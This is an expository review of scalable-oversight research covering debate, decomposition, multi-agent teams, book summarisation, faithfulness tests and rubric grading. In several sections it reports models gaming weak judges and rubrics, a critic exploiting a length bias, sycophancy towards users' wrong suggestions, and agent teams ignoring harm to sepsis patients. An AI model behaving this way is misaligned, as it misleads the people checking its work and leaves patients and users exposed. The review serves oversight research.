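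An author can sometimes make an argument more stable. To justify reopening the bridge, the AI system could offer a load test, a diver's inspection and months of sensor readings, any two of which would be convincing without the third. The prover needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that a supervisor can check a single system's work with relatively few human judgements and no opponent, provided the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong.

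Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people each question could make many tasks robust in this way. But this wouldn't make a long chain of steps robust. If ten people judge each of 100 steps, they give 1,000 answers, but changing six on a single step can still overturn the conclusion. The argument needs separate routes to the conclusion.

Stability also doesn't help with a subclaim that nobody wrote down. These methods all assume that the subclaims, if true, are enough to establish the conclusion. Ought's judges were poor at noticing when they weren't, and a stable argument for reopening the bridge could still leave out the barge.

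### Trials with people and models

Recent experiments mostly test the simpler question of whether an opponent helps the judge at all. The largest study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which had 507 participants across five experiments. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

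Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This is encouraging, but random guessing would score 50%. The percentages also imply groups of only about 80 to 90 people, so the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance. Weighted voting in small groups raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. With models as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

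*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. The study paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and compared debate with letting one model defend its own answer. A critic helped in three of the five pairings, reducing the share of bad answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism.

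Debate can also look better than it is because it uses more computing power. In *VeRA* (2026), replacing a single judge with debate among models cut the number of wrong answers accepted from about 25 to 3, out of 195 candidates. But debate used up to 25 model calls per candidate, compared with one for the single judge.

The pressure to fool a judge appears mainly in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

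The critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without this limit, it learned to write very long criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. The limit fixed this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

In all these trials a capable opponent had a fair chance of finding the flaw, so they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) came closer to testing such arguments by training language models to play the prover-estimator game itself. The models did not learn the honest strategies that the theory recommends. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that gave the judge no information. The proofs show that good strategies exist, but not that ordinary training will find them.

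## Language models in place of crowd workers

A language model doesn't get bored or turn down long jobs, so some of the crowd's failures shouldn't recur when models do the work. But splitting up the task can still cause failures. A model given only page 187 of the bridge report would lack the information on page 95, just as a person would.

### How the two kinds of worker differ

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 107 papers, 68 about crowd workflows and 39 about chains, in which a language model's output from one subtask feeds into the next. Crowd workers and models both had trouble with long instructions. People tended to concentrate on the beginning or the end, and models ignored large parts of a long prompt. Models made up facts more often than people did, but crowd workers got tired, and some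 overdid the work because a rejected submission could keep them from getting future jobs. People editing the same document were sometimes so wary of changing each other's text that they got too little done.

The survey stops in August 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then. This is roughly how the two compare now:

| | Crowd worker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one job | Usually minutes | Long enough for many hours' worth of skilled work |
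| Memory | Learns the job, then usually leaves | Keeps what is in its current context, but a second agent starts without it |
| Reading | A few pages | Hundreds of pages, though often less accurately as the text gets longer |
| Cost | Low pay for each subtask | Usually lower still, but a team can use several times as much as one agent |
| Skill | Varies, and often lacks specialist knowledge | Strong where software can check the answer, weaker on questions of judgement |
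| Errors | Partly different from person to person | Often the same from one copy to the next |

Models can read long texts, which makes some context loss easy to avoid. Workers needed a tree of summaries to rate passages of *Hard Feelings*, but a model can read the whole story.

Redundancy helps less with language models because their errors are alike. Designers of chains try to create variety by raising the model's randomness setting, giving it different roles or mixing models. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that this randomness doesn't replace the differences between people.

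### Rebuilding the old workflows

In 2023 Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had students rebuild six published crowd workflows, with language models doing the workers' subtasks. The results varied widely with the complexity of the task, according to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the exercise as evidence that models respond well to instructions that ask for a comparison but are worse than people at choosing among subtasks. Turkomatic depended on that kind of choice, because each worker had to decide whether to do a task or divide it. The exercise was a course assignment, so some of the variation probably came from the students' prompts.

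Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three crowd workflows with a language model: one that sorts items into categories, Soylent's method of shortening text, and one that writes short stories. Crowd raters preferred the workflow's stories to those the model wrote from a single prompt. But the model needed more explicit help than the crowd to produce varied ideas. A crowd workflow gets some of its variety by hiring different people.

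Around the same time, it became harder to tell human workers from language models. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined summaries of medical abstracts submitted by Mechanical Turk workers and concluded that machines already produced much of the text that requesters were buying from people. The classic crowd experiments predate this problem, but in newer ones models may have done some of the crowd's work.

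These early results with models are now mostly of historical interest, since a current model can probably shorten a paragraph well without three separate stages. But the two literatures use different baselines, and that difference still matters. Crowd researchers often compared their workflows with hiring a professional, so a workflow could succeed by being cheaper. Researchers on chains usually compare them with a single call to the same model, which is always cheaper than several calls, so a chain is worth using only if it produces better work.

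### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison for agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately, and software puts their outputs together without comparing them.
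- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the job, checks what the others produce and combines it.
- In a decentralised team, agents discuss the job until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk to each other.

Every team had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning as a single agent. These are the average success rates on six sets of tasks, with the best and worst kind of team for each:

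| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software problems | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did far better on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another looked for news about regulators. Neither had to wait for the other, and the orchestrator combined their findings at the end.

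Teams of agents did badly at Minecraft crafting because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The team used its budget on messages about subtasks it didn't need.

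The shared budget makes teams look somewhat worse than they might in practice. If a company paid for each agent on a team to think as long as an agent working alone, it would probably see smaller losses. The results on the two sets of programming tasks are less certain, because each model and team attempted only 20 of them.

Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. They put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. This is only a rough guide, since a decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. But the finding suggests that as models get better, splitting the work will improve results on fewer tasks.

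The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of extra work based on the agents' logs, and don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On average, single agents failed at 53% of tasks, independent teams at 63% and centralised teams at 54%. Independent teams didn't vote, so their results provide little evidence about redundancy.

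An orchestrator did help agents keep track of information. Single agents failed to use established information at rates between 16% and 25%, compared with 24% for independent teams, 11% for decentralised teams and 8% for centralised teams. So an agent can have a fact available and still fail to use it, like the relay players with their ten pages of notes.

Larger teams of agents spend more of their effort communicating. Kim and colleagues estimate that a single agent needs seven turns, a team of six about 69, and a team of ten about 157. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building apps used the least text per agent when they had about eight members, although total use kept rising as teams grew. Text per agent measures efficiency, so this result doesn't show that teams of eight build the best apps.

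In one of Kim's smaller experiments, on web research, centralised teams with strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers also beat a team made up entirely of strong models, by 42% to 32%, but mixing strong and weak models made centralised teams worse with OpenAI's and Google's. The experiment is mildly encouraging for supervision because it suggests that a weak coordinator can get good work out of stronger agents. But these agents were trying to help, and the coordinator didn't have to find mistakes that they had reason to hide.

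### Splitting a long text among models

Reading is one job where splitting might still help a capable model. GPT-4o, released in 2024, could already take in 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of the 300-page bridge report, but a model doesn't necessarily use all of a text well just because the text fits.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates three sources of error. Model noise is the accuracy a model loses because the text is long. Task noise comes from dividing a text whose parts depend on each other, and aggregator noise comes from combining the partial answers. Splitting the text into shorter pieces reduces model noise but introduces the other two, so it is worthwhile only if the reduction in model noise is larger than the error it adds.

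Suppose the officer wants a list of every repair in the bridge report, and a model that reads all 300 pages finds 80 of the 100 repairs. Five copies that read 60 pages each find 95, but a sixth loses five while merging their lists, so splitting the work raises the total from 80 to 90. If the officer instead asks whether the report contradicts itself, the five copies may do much worse than one model reading the whole report. The copy that reads that lorries must cross one at a time may never see the plan that allows them in both lanes.

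Crowds faced the same trade-off in *Dropping the Baton?*, where small pieces were best for extracting facts but bad for deciding which reports mattered. Models can handle much longer pieces than people can, so a supervisor can divide a text into fewer pieces.

### Familiar failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The types fall into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result.

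*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists many of the types, and several have close counterparts among the crowd's mistakes:

| Failure in an agent team | Similar failure in a crowd |
|---|---|
| An agent ignores its instructions | A worker proofreading a paragraph full of mistakes corrects one letter |
| An agent doesn't ask about an unclear request | Turkomatic's workers take "chairs" to mean furniture |
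| An agent doesn't pass on what it knows | CrowdIA's workers leave out that a terrorist worked at the stock exchange |
| A checker approves a wrong result | Soylent's voters accept an ungrammatical sentence |

Similar failures by crowd workers and agents may have different causes. Most crowd workflows gave workers nobody to ask, whereas agents sometimes don't ask when they could.

Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would solve these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if they are badly structured. Their view was partly a forecast, based on the models and frameworks of the time. Better models ought to make some of the failures rarer, such as ignoring instructions, but even a capable agent will struggle if it never receives a fact it needs.

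*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two more failures that would be familiar to crowd researchers, in teams of agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. The workers who repeated that Cedric Whappadder was going to collect a carpet made the same mistake.

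Agent teams can also fail without anyone noticing. In *MAESTRO* (2026), failed runs often finished without any error message. Several models that were shown the team's final answer and the correct one disagreed about what had caused the failure. Such disagreement makes it harder to send work back to the step that caused a mistake, since someone has to identify that step first.

### A problem outside everyone's subtask

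A team can also do harm because nobody treats a problem as their own. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) with programs that decide whether hospital patients need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the program among eight coders who couldn't message each other. All the agents in a team were copies of the same Claude model.

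The task forced a choice between safety and money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed sepsis case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, which would leave at least half of the sepsis patients untreated.

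Single agents leaned further towards safety than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught an average of 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 patient cases than the single agent's programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

But better models don't always have a larger gap. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between more views and less misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

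Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to run the whole program on patient data, so they often didn't discover that it missed cases. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list the same problem among crowd workers who work together. People may hold back to save effort, though, while these agents seem to have been keeping to their assigned subtask.

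The statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program and noticed harm reduced the gap to 17 points, and adding whether any agent had tried to fix the harm reduced it to four. Most of the reduction therefore came from attempts to fix the problem. But an agent that tries to catch more sepsis cases has already chosen safety over cost, so this measure partly describes the gap instead of explaining it. The model that labelled these behaviours also had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the link between diffused responsibility and the gap was weaker.

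The experiments with remedies are more useful, because Srinivasan and colleagues changed one part of the team's organisation at a time:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis gap |
|---|---|
| Coders or the manager review each piece of code | Didn't close it, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems |
| Every coder is personally responsible for the safety of the whole program | Didn't close it |
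| All agents share a group chat | Helped partly with the two newest models |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Helped a little, but not consistently |
| One coder is responsible for safety and may change any file | Closed it with three of the five models |
| Safety document and responsible coder together | Closed it reliably |

Making one agent responsible often worked, although making every agent responsible did not. The one responsible agent had a reason to test the whole program and the authority to change code that others had written. The document seems to have helped instead by making each coder more cautious. Combining the responsible agent with the document also worked best in the news task, though it left an eight-point gap with Opus 4.6. In a third set of tests, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Opus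 4.1's team above the single agent's.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strictest form of factored cognition. The coders mostly kept to their own subtasks, as that form requires, but the problem was in how the parts worked together, so somebody had to look at all of them. Turkomatic's requesters and the team leads in flash organisations did this for their crowds. One agent can check eight pieces of a small program together. If a job is too large for any agent to understand, a safety lead would have to rely on summaries and could miss whatever they left out.

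### When the worker can stay all day

Models can now work on one job for much longer than Ought's relay players could. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

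One model can do 27 hours of work without a handoff, equivalent to 162 of Ought's ten-minute turns. Ought's longest relay involved 41 players and took less than seven hours.

Ten minutes doesn't seem to be a natural limit for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. So dividing a 20-minute job into two-minute pieces may not make it much easier for a model, though it would help a crowd worker a lot.

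The horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that differences in how fast people work could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The rate of improvement was much less sensitive to such errors.

Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those suggested by OpenAI's data and 41 times those suggested by Google's. This is a serious objection to treating 27 hours as a typical day's work for an AI agent, but it matters less for the comparison with crowds, since even a model limited to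 one hour would have six times as long as a relay player.

The main constraint is therefore now the person who has to check the work, rather than the short-lived worker. Suppose a model succeeds at a 27-hour task half the time, and a supervisor has five copies attempt it separately. If their failures are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.5^5). When software can test the answer, the supervisor keeps one that passes. Otherwise someone has to read all five attempts. At three hours each, that is 15 hours of skilled work to find a good one, and if the copies have made the same mistake, there may be none to find.

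Handing the checking to another model helps only if that model has good judgement. METR's results on judgement were less impressive, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to a supervisor's job than finding a bug that a test can confirm.

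This changes what we can learn from the crowd experiments. Developers no longer need to know whether strangers can write a program ten minutes at a time, because a model can write it alone. But a human reviewer still reads slowly and, like the relay players, starts with little idea of how the program works. A person checking 27 hours of a model's work may have more than ten minutes, but also much more to read.

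## Training and checking models through smaller questions

Splitting up a long piece of AI work might make the work more accurate, reduce the time needed to check it, or make the model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it shows how the model really reached its answer. Most trials of decomposition with models measured only one of these benefits, and in some, a gain in one meant a loss in another.

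### Amplification with a known method

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems in 2018. In one, the model received a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and had to compute where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. A short program took the human's place and split each question in half. To find an item's position after 50 shuffles, it queried the model for the position after 25, then used that result to query the position 25 shuffles later. The program could look up the result of a single shuffle, but nobody gave the model the answer to any harder question.

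For comparison, the researchers trained a similar model directly on correct answers. The amplified model learned all five problems almost as quickly, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while the program demonstrated how to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem. If the same holds for real tasks, teaching a model to divide a problem could take people far less work than supplying the answers.

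The program always split questions correctly, but the model still lost some accuracy at each level because answering a hard question requires several correct subanswers. The trial shows that this kind of training can work without an answer key when someone already knows how to split the problem.

### Summaries of whole books

Three years later, OpenAI tried a more realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so software cut each book into about 200 passages, mainly by length. The model summarised the passages, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the book, as in the upward half of a context tree.

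People trained the model by writing summaries themselves and by choosing the better of two that it wrote. They saw the text the model received and summaries of what came before it, but not the rest of the book. Higher in the tree, this text consisted of the model's own summaries. People judged each new summary only against that text, so a summary that repeated an earlier mistake could still get a good rating.

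To test the finished model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. The human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average.

Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour. Together, that was more than 50 times as long as a person needed for one of the smaller summarising tasks, each of which covers only one piece of the book. Wu and colleagues' timings suggest that a person needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At that rate, checking all 200 passages would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book.

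So the saving came from checking only some of the pieces and relying on the model to apply what it learned to the others. This worked quite well in training, where a model trained only on the opening of each book (10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them) did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. But finding that a sample of summaries is good gives much less assurance about one particular book, because an unchecked passage may contain the important detail, like page 95 of the bridge report.

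The summaries also lost context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given too little of the chapter to make this clear, and it wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Many of the book summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Themes that build up through small details were especially hard to keep, because each detail can seem too minor to include in a chapter summary.

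These problems also made supervision harder. People agreed less often about which summary was better when the text they judged the summaries against was less coherent. Wu and colleagues wanted people to judge summaries against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid, but this was difficult because the model could read only a short stretch of text at a time.

The researchers did not train a comparison model on judgements of whole-book summaries. With the same amount of human time, they could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 books, which they thought would probably be too few. The trial therefore shows that splitting the task made it practical to supervise, but it can't show how much quality was lost.

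### Repairing the step that failed

People had a different job in a later trial at Ought, described in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). They built programs that used language models to answer questions about research papers. The simplest version picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. When an answer was wrong, the developers checked a record of every step to find the one that had failed, then rewrote it or split it into smaller steps.

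This greatly improved accuracy on papers that the developers had set aside for testing:

| Question | Answers tested | Simple version | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did patients keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

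The placebo question shows why it helps to see the steps. The simple version made 14 mistakes, each time overlooking a placebo because it had picked the wrong paragraph. Without a record of the steps, the developers would have had trouble telling whether the model had misread the right paragraph or never received it. They then had the model check each paragraph and combine the results.

Not all of the improvement came from splitting, though. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" scored 94% on the first question but only 10% on the second. The developers also tried copying their own way of reasoning, listing the groups of patients and asking whether any had received a placebo, but this contributed almost nothing. On the last two questions in the table, much of the improvement came from showing the model examples of good answers.

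Context loss was hard to repair. Some paragraphs described a group of patients without naming the trial it belonged to, so the developers had a model add the missing information in brackets. With these additions, the program's accuracy at identifying the experiments in a paper rose from 55% to 65%, but its accuracy on how well patients kept to the treatment fell from 61% to 54%. Reppert and colleagues thought the additions were mostly distracting on the second task, because the relevant paragraphs already made sense alone.

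The developers knew which results to investigate because they had the correct answers, as did the researchers who had crowds work on the bomb plot. A supervisor could still use this method to build a system on questions with known answers, then apply that system to questions whose answers are unknown. The study measured only accuracy, not whether the record saved the developers time.

### Reasoning that affects the answer

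Checking a model's reasoning steps is useful only if those steps influenced its answer. A model that writes out its reasoning in one go may already be leaning towards an answer and write steps to justify it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting the question into smaller ones would prevent this.

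Suppose a user asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that the answer is probably no. The model could split this into one question about when The Shins formed and another about when Paramore formed. If it answers each in a separate context, without the comparison or the user's guess, it can't tailor either date to that guess.

The researchers gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared this with two other methods. In one, the model reasoned step by step as usual. In the other, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single context, with the original question still in view. The model did all the splitting and answering, and the researchers tested its reasoning by tampering with it or with the question:

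| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the answer depend much more on the written reasoning and made the model less likely to follow the user's suggestion, but they lowered accuracy by about four points. The model scored 79.7% without written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the benefit of reasoning. Hiding the rest of the question probably explains both the lower accuracy and the user's weaker influence, since it removes useful information along with the user's suggestion.

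Writing subquestions was not enough to make the reasoning faithful. When the model answered them all in one context, planted mistakes affected the answer more often than with ordinary reasoning, but the user's wrong suggestions also affected it more often. In another test, making A the correct answer to every example in the prompt barely affected any of the three methods.

These tests measure whether an answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right. A supervisor would want mistakes in the reasoning to affect the answer, because checking the reasoning then helps them check the answer. But this dependence also makes it easier for one bad subanswer to ruin the result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which is now very old, so the size of the trade-off may have changed.

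The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, then asked them again without fixing the problem. Newer models seem better at writing self-contained pieces. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a model split 15 answers into 410 claims, and only 13 of them needed more context. That is still nearly one per answer, and restating an existing claim is probably easier than thinking of a good subquestion.

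Splitting can also improve accuracy when a model does the checking. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that an automated fact-checker gained 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims when it checked their parts separately, but only 0.2 points on simple claims. The gain is hard to interpret because the paper describes two rules for combining the verdicts on the parts: taking a majority vote, and rejecting the claim if any part is false.

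### Experts who can each rule out one answer

Some questions involve several fields but are hard to split. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposed using such judgements to measure how often an AI system is right.

For each multiple-choice question, software picks one option at random and sends the question to an expert in that field. The expert only has to decide whether that option is correct. If it isn't, the supervisor has learned one wrong answer and can check whether the AI system chose it. With *K* options, the system's accuracy is then:

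```
accuracy = (K − 1) × share of questions where the system avoided the ruled-out option − (K − 2)
```

Suppose there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A system that is 70% accurate is wrong 30% of the time, and the expert has ruled out its answer in about a third of those cases, or about 10% of all cases.

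The supervisor needs more judgements than with full answers because each judgement provides less information. For a system that is 70% accurate on questions with four options, an equally precise estimate takes almost four times as many judgements. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71 times as many.

The method worked fairly well on summaries of medical research, where it estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% using ordinary labels. On Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 26.6% and 21.7% respectively. Yin and colleagues generated the expert judgements from the answer key instead of asking experts, so the trial tested the statistics but not whether specialists can reliably rule out their own field.

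The method also measures how accurate a system is overall, but can't confirm that any individual answer is right. Yin and colleagues suggest that it could help find software bugs by asking engineers whether the bug is in their own component. This could fail if each component works alone but the components don't fit together, like the load limit and the traffic plan in the bridge report.

### Grading item by item

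A more common way to split up a judgement is to use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Someone writes the list in advance, and a person or model checks the answer against each item. The score is usually the points earned divided by the points available.

A rubric for reports on the closed bridge might give three points for mentioning damage since the load test and one point for each of seven routine facts. A report with all seven facts but no mention of the barge would score 7 out of 10, while one that mentions the barge but only three of the facts would score 6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model trained on such scores can learn to make up for a serious omission by satisfying easier items. One alternative is to group items and award a group's points only if the answer satisfies every item in it, which is closer to the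 weakest-link rule in Ought's argument experiment.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores to train a small model on medical and science questions, with another model as the judge. Three stronger models rechecked the judge's decisions but did not influence the training.

With a weak judge, the model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of newly earned points early in training and 65% at the end. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part item, merely implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the right claim.

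A better judge couldn't fix problems with the rubric. The three stronger models compared answers from a model trained with the better judge to the original model's answers. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

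Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the points rewarded answers for including something. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the rubrics. All the judges were models, so the results don't show how people would have rated the answers.

A detailed set of scores can still mislead a supervisor who looks only at the total. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) found that the total can rise during training while some aspects of quality steadily get worse. By tracking each aspect separately, a supervisor could at least notice this, which is harder with a single overall rating.

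Rubrics can work well when the difference in quality is large. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared work by two AI systems without knowing which system had produced each piece. Rubric scores agreed very closely with the bankers' preferences when one system was much better. For systems closer in quality, the scores matched the bankers' views on accuracy better than their views on formatting, as the rubric's designers intended.

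### Lawyers judging parts and wholes

A controlled trial of decomposed checking would give people the same answers to check, either whole or in parts, and compare their accuracy and time. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *JudgmentBench*, for which they recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments or reviewing contracts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work.

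For some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer with a rubric written by legal experts. For others, they read two whole answers and chose the better one. They alternated between the two methods, and no lawyer used both on the same task.

| | Scoring by rubric | Comparing whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the intended better answer higher | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

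Random guessing would get 50%, so the rubrics barely separated better answers from worse ones. They also took more than twice as long. On about three quarters of the items, answers of different quality got the same score. This may be because the rubrics listed what an answer should contain, while the better answers differed mainly in depth and reasoning.

But the trial changed two things at once. The lawyers who used rubrics scored one answer at a time, while the others compared two, and people are often better at comparing things than at scoring them. To separate these effects, some lawyers would have to compare two answers item by item, or score whole answers without a rubric.

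The better answers also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. Some of the extra length may have reflected more careful work, so it would be unfair to treat the whole effect as bias. Length may also help explain the lawyers' speed, since they could see which answer was longer without reading either closely.

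The "excellent" answers may also not have been much better than the "good" ones. When GPT-5.4 compared them, it preferred the excellent answer only 69 times out of 100. And a supervisor often needs to know whether an answer contains a serious mistake, not which of two acceptable answers is better. The researchers did not plant known mistakes in the answers, so the trial can't show which method would have caught more mistakes.
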